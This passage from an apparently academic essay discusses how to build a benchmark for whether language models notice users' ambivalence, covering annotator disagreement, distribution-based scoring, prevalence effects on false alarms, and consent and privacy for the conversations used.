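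A benchmark could use the same method to work out the right answer at each turn. Before the smoker has revealed anything, the right answer is "cannot tell". If they have revealed only that smoking calms them, the model should report a reason against quitting and answer "cannot tell" on whether they have a reason to quit. Once they add that they worry about their breathing, the model should report both reasons.

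The disadvantage is that simulated ambivalence can be too obvious. *GenAI for Social Work Field Education* (Sungarda, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that plays clients for social work students. Its instructions for a client in contemplation include phrases such as "I go back and forth" and "Part of me thinks ... but another part ...". They also tell the client to keep weighing pros and cons while putting off any commitment. This helps students learn what ambivalence sounds like, but a model could recognise such a client by the phrases alone. Real users may mention their reasons only in passing and many messages apart.

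The main score should come from real conversations. Simulated ones are more useful for building matched pairs and for testing how much evidence a model needs. If a model does much better on simulated clients than on real people, the simulation is probably too easy.

### Keeping disagreement

Annotation projects usually remove disagreement between annotators. The three annotators in Kummervold and colleagues' study gave the same label to only 57% of 2,722 tweets (kappa 0.56). They then discussed the rest until they agreed, although they noted that 7% "could be open to interpretation". Chen and colleagues settled the labels for AnnoMI's acted sessions by majority vote and recorded 258 client utterances with low agreement. Most of the sessions had only one labeller, so nobody knows how many other utterances people would have disagreed about.

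Removing disagreement is a particular problem for ambivalence, because readers are likely to differ on a two-sided message. In *Mixed Feelings, Single Polarity*, Öhman and Mohammad (2026) examined GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments labelled with emotions. Individual annotators combined positive and negative emotions in 3.8% of their emotional judgements. After a filter kept only the emotions chosen by at least two annotators, 2.7% of the comments had both. These percentages have different denominators, so the difference between them doesn't directly measure what the filter removed.

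Some studies already preserve disagreement between annotators. *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming* (2020) collected eight judgements for each of 2,050 opinions to study how answers varied with the annotators' demographic background. Kostikova and colleagues use *soft labels*, which record the share of annotators or models that chose each answer. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) describes a method for training language models on such labels. In the part of GoEmotions it used, only 22% of the comments had a single emotion label. However, *Modelling Emotions is an Elusive Pursuit in Affective Computing* (2026) points out that researchers usually reduce the answers to one label even when a dataset allows several.

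A benchmark for ambivalence should publish every annotator's ratings, because averages can make disagreement look like ambivalence. If five annotators all rate the user's reasons for and against at 3, they agree that the user is torn. If three rate them 4 and 0 while two rate them 0 and 4, perhaps because the message is sarcastic, none of them sees a torn user, but the averages (2.4 and 1.6) suggest reasons on both sides.

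Models can be scored against the whole distribution of answers. Let $p_k$ be the share of annotators who chose answer $k$, and $q_k$ the probability that the model gives it. One simple measure of the distance between them is

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

Suppose six of ten annotators call a user ambivalent, three say not ambivalent and one says "cannot tell". A model that gives these answers probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% is at a distance of 0 from the annotators' answers. A model that gives 100% to "ambivalent" is at a distance of 0.4, and one that gives 100% to "not ambivalent" is at 0.7. If the majority label were the only correct answer, the first two models would both be right, although the second is overconfident.

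With few annotators, the shares are only rough estimates. If readers in general are evenly divided about a message, the standard error of the share is 22 percentage points with five annotators and still 16 with ten. Ten annotators for every message would be expensive, so researchers could start with three and add more where those three disagree.

Annotators should also say how sure they are. In Mu and colleagues' data, kappas between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.22 to 0.62 on all tweets, and from 0.41 to 0.90 on those the annotators were most confident about. But keeping only the confident labels would leave a benchmark of easy cases. *SCRum-9* (2025), a dataset of replies to rumours, takes a better approach by requiring annotators who rate their confidence at 3 or lower to give a second choice.

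Having a language model suggest labels for people to correct can save money, but annotators may find a suggested label hard to ignore. *B-CARE* (Sabbaghan and Caragea, 2026) provides some evidence for this concern, although its experiment didn't involve human annotators. It had a model rate the evidence for each possible stance from 0 to 3 in order to find another model's mistakes. The model was slightly better at this when it couldn't see the other model's answer.

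Where possible, users should rate their own reasons for and against the same object. Asking at the end of the conversation is safer, because asking earlier could make them notice a conflict or change what they write next. Their ratings should stay separate from the annotators', since users can have doubts that the text doesn't show.

### Three scores for each model

Labelling is the simplest test. The model gets the annotators' instructions and rates the same messages.

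To test whether the model notices ambivalence unprompted, researchers could ask it to write a short note for a colleague who will take over the conversation, without mentioning motivation or feelings in the request. Scorers would then check whether the note includes both sides of the conflict. In the job offer conversation, a note written after message 4 would count as a miss if it included only "wants an acceptance email".

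The matched pairs allow a simple test of the model's replies. A rater reads two conversations that end in the same request, along with the model's two replies in random order, and tries to match each reply to its user. If raters are right only half the time, the model isn't adapting its replies to the user's state. This proposed test measures only whether the replies differ recognisably. A model could pass by lecturing every torn user about their doubts, so other raters also need to judge whether each reply would suit the user. For the applicant who is torn about the master's, a good reply would probably help with the application and mention the debt in a sentence or two.

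Each test needs a fresh copy of the conversation, because asking a model to name the user's state can change its next reply. Researchers can then compare the results for each item to see whether a model misses ambivalence, recognises it only when asked, or recognises it without acting on it.

People should take the same labelling test as the models, with scoring that is fair to both. Kummervold and colleagues' model matched the agreed labels 82% of the time, compared with 78% to 83% for the individual annotators. But the annotators had helped to decide those labels, which gave them an advantage. Kostikova and colleagues avoid this by scoring each annotator against the consensus of the others. On their first test set, people had a macro-F1 of 0.78 on the four main labels, and the best model, GPT-4, had 0.73. The same method would work for ambivalence, with results for the ambivalent items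 shown separately.

### When few users are ambivalent

Results should show how often a model misses ambivalent users and how often it flags other users by mistake. *Sensitivity* is the share of ambivalent users that the model flags, and *specificity* is the share of other users that it does not flag. The usefulness of a model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% still depends on what share of users are ambivalent.

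Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot and 5% of them, 50 people, are ambivalent. The model flags 40 of these. It also flags 10% of the other 950, which is 95 people. Only 40 of the 135 people it flags are ambivalent, or about 30%. In general, if $p$ is the share of users who are ambivalent,

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}$$

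The same model gives very different results in other groups of 1,000:

| Ambivalent users | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 89% |

Benchmarks often contain equal numbers of positive and negative cases because this makes good use of annotators' time. A model whose flags are right 89% of the time on such a benchmark would be right less often with real users if ambivalence is rarer among them. At 5% prevalence, the model would need a specificity of about 96% for half of its flags to be right.

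Chu and colleagues found a similar result in practice. A program classified about 556,000 tweets about hookah as positive or negative. The researchers then looked for people who had posted both kinds, and excluded anyone with more than five times as many of one as of the other. This left 12,861 people, or 4.4% of the total. Two coders read all the tweets of 129 of them and judged only 37 (29%) to be clearly ambivalent.

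The program's mistakes explain some of the false alarms, since only 59% of the tweets it labelled negative were negative. The tweets also covered six months, so some people may have changed their minds. Even among the 37, one person had written in one tweet that they hadn't smoked hookah all year and in another that they would spend Ramadan nights smoking it. This could be ambivalence, but it could also be a lapse or a new plan.

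Nobody knows what share of chatbot users are ambivalent about the thing they ask about. Studies of emotion give a rough idea of how often people express mixed feelings in text. In GoEmotions, the share of judgements that combined positive and negative emotions rose from 1% for the shortest comments to 6% for the longest. In *Emotion Transcription in Conversation* (2026), about 5.6% of the non-neutral free-text descriptions of emotions mentioned more than one emotion. Not all of these were ambivalent. One person was sad about a memory but also felt that the listener was sympathetic, so the two feelings had different objects.

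Researchers could estimate the true share of ambivalent users by checking random samples of the users a model flags and of those it doesn't. In the example with 1,000 people, the model flags 13.5% of users. If checks show that 30% of these and 1.2% of the rest are ambivalent, the estimate is 0.135 × 0.30 + 0.865 × 0.012, or about 5%. Kostikova and colleagues use a more elaborate correction of this kind and find that it brings the trends in their data closer to those in the human labels.

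### Consent and privacy

Conversations that reveal ambivalence are often sensitive, because people may mention a drinking problem or say they are thinking of leaving their partner. The usual protection is to remove names. Kummervold and colleagues replaced all usernames and links before annotation. Chu and colleagues also replaced usernames and had approval from their university's ethics board. But they printed tweets from ten people word for word, so anyone could have searched for the text to find out who wrote it.

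Removing names protects people even less in a long conversation. The user with the job offer never gives a name, but a colleague could probably identify someone who is moving to Leeds for £6,000 more and whose sister is moving in with their mother. The mother and sister also haven't agreed to have their details included. Researchers would have to change such details without changing the reasons for and against the move, and check that annotators still give the same ratings.

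People should be able to agree to research without agreeing to publication. The public version of the video dataset by González-González and colleagues contains only participants who consented to public release. Designers of a chat benchmark could also ask users separately whether companies may train models on their conversations, since advertisers would value a system that detects wavering customers. Users should see the annotators' labels before they decide, because they may be happy to share what they wrote but not a judgement that they have doubts about their marriage.

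The people who refuse to let their conversations be published may be those with the most serious conflicts, so a fully public benchmark could contain mostly mild cases. With these users' permission, researchers could keep their conversations on a secure server, run models there and publish only the scores. This would also keep the conversations out of future models' training data.
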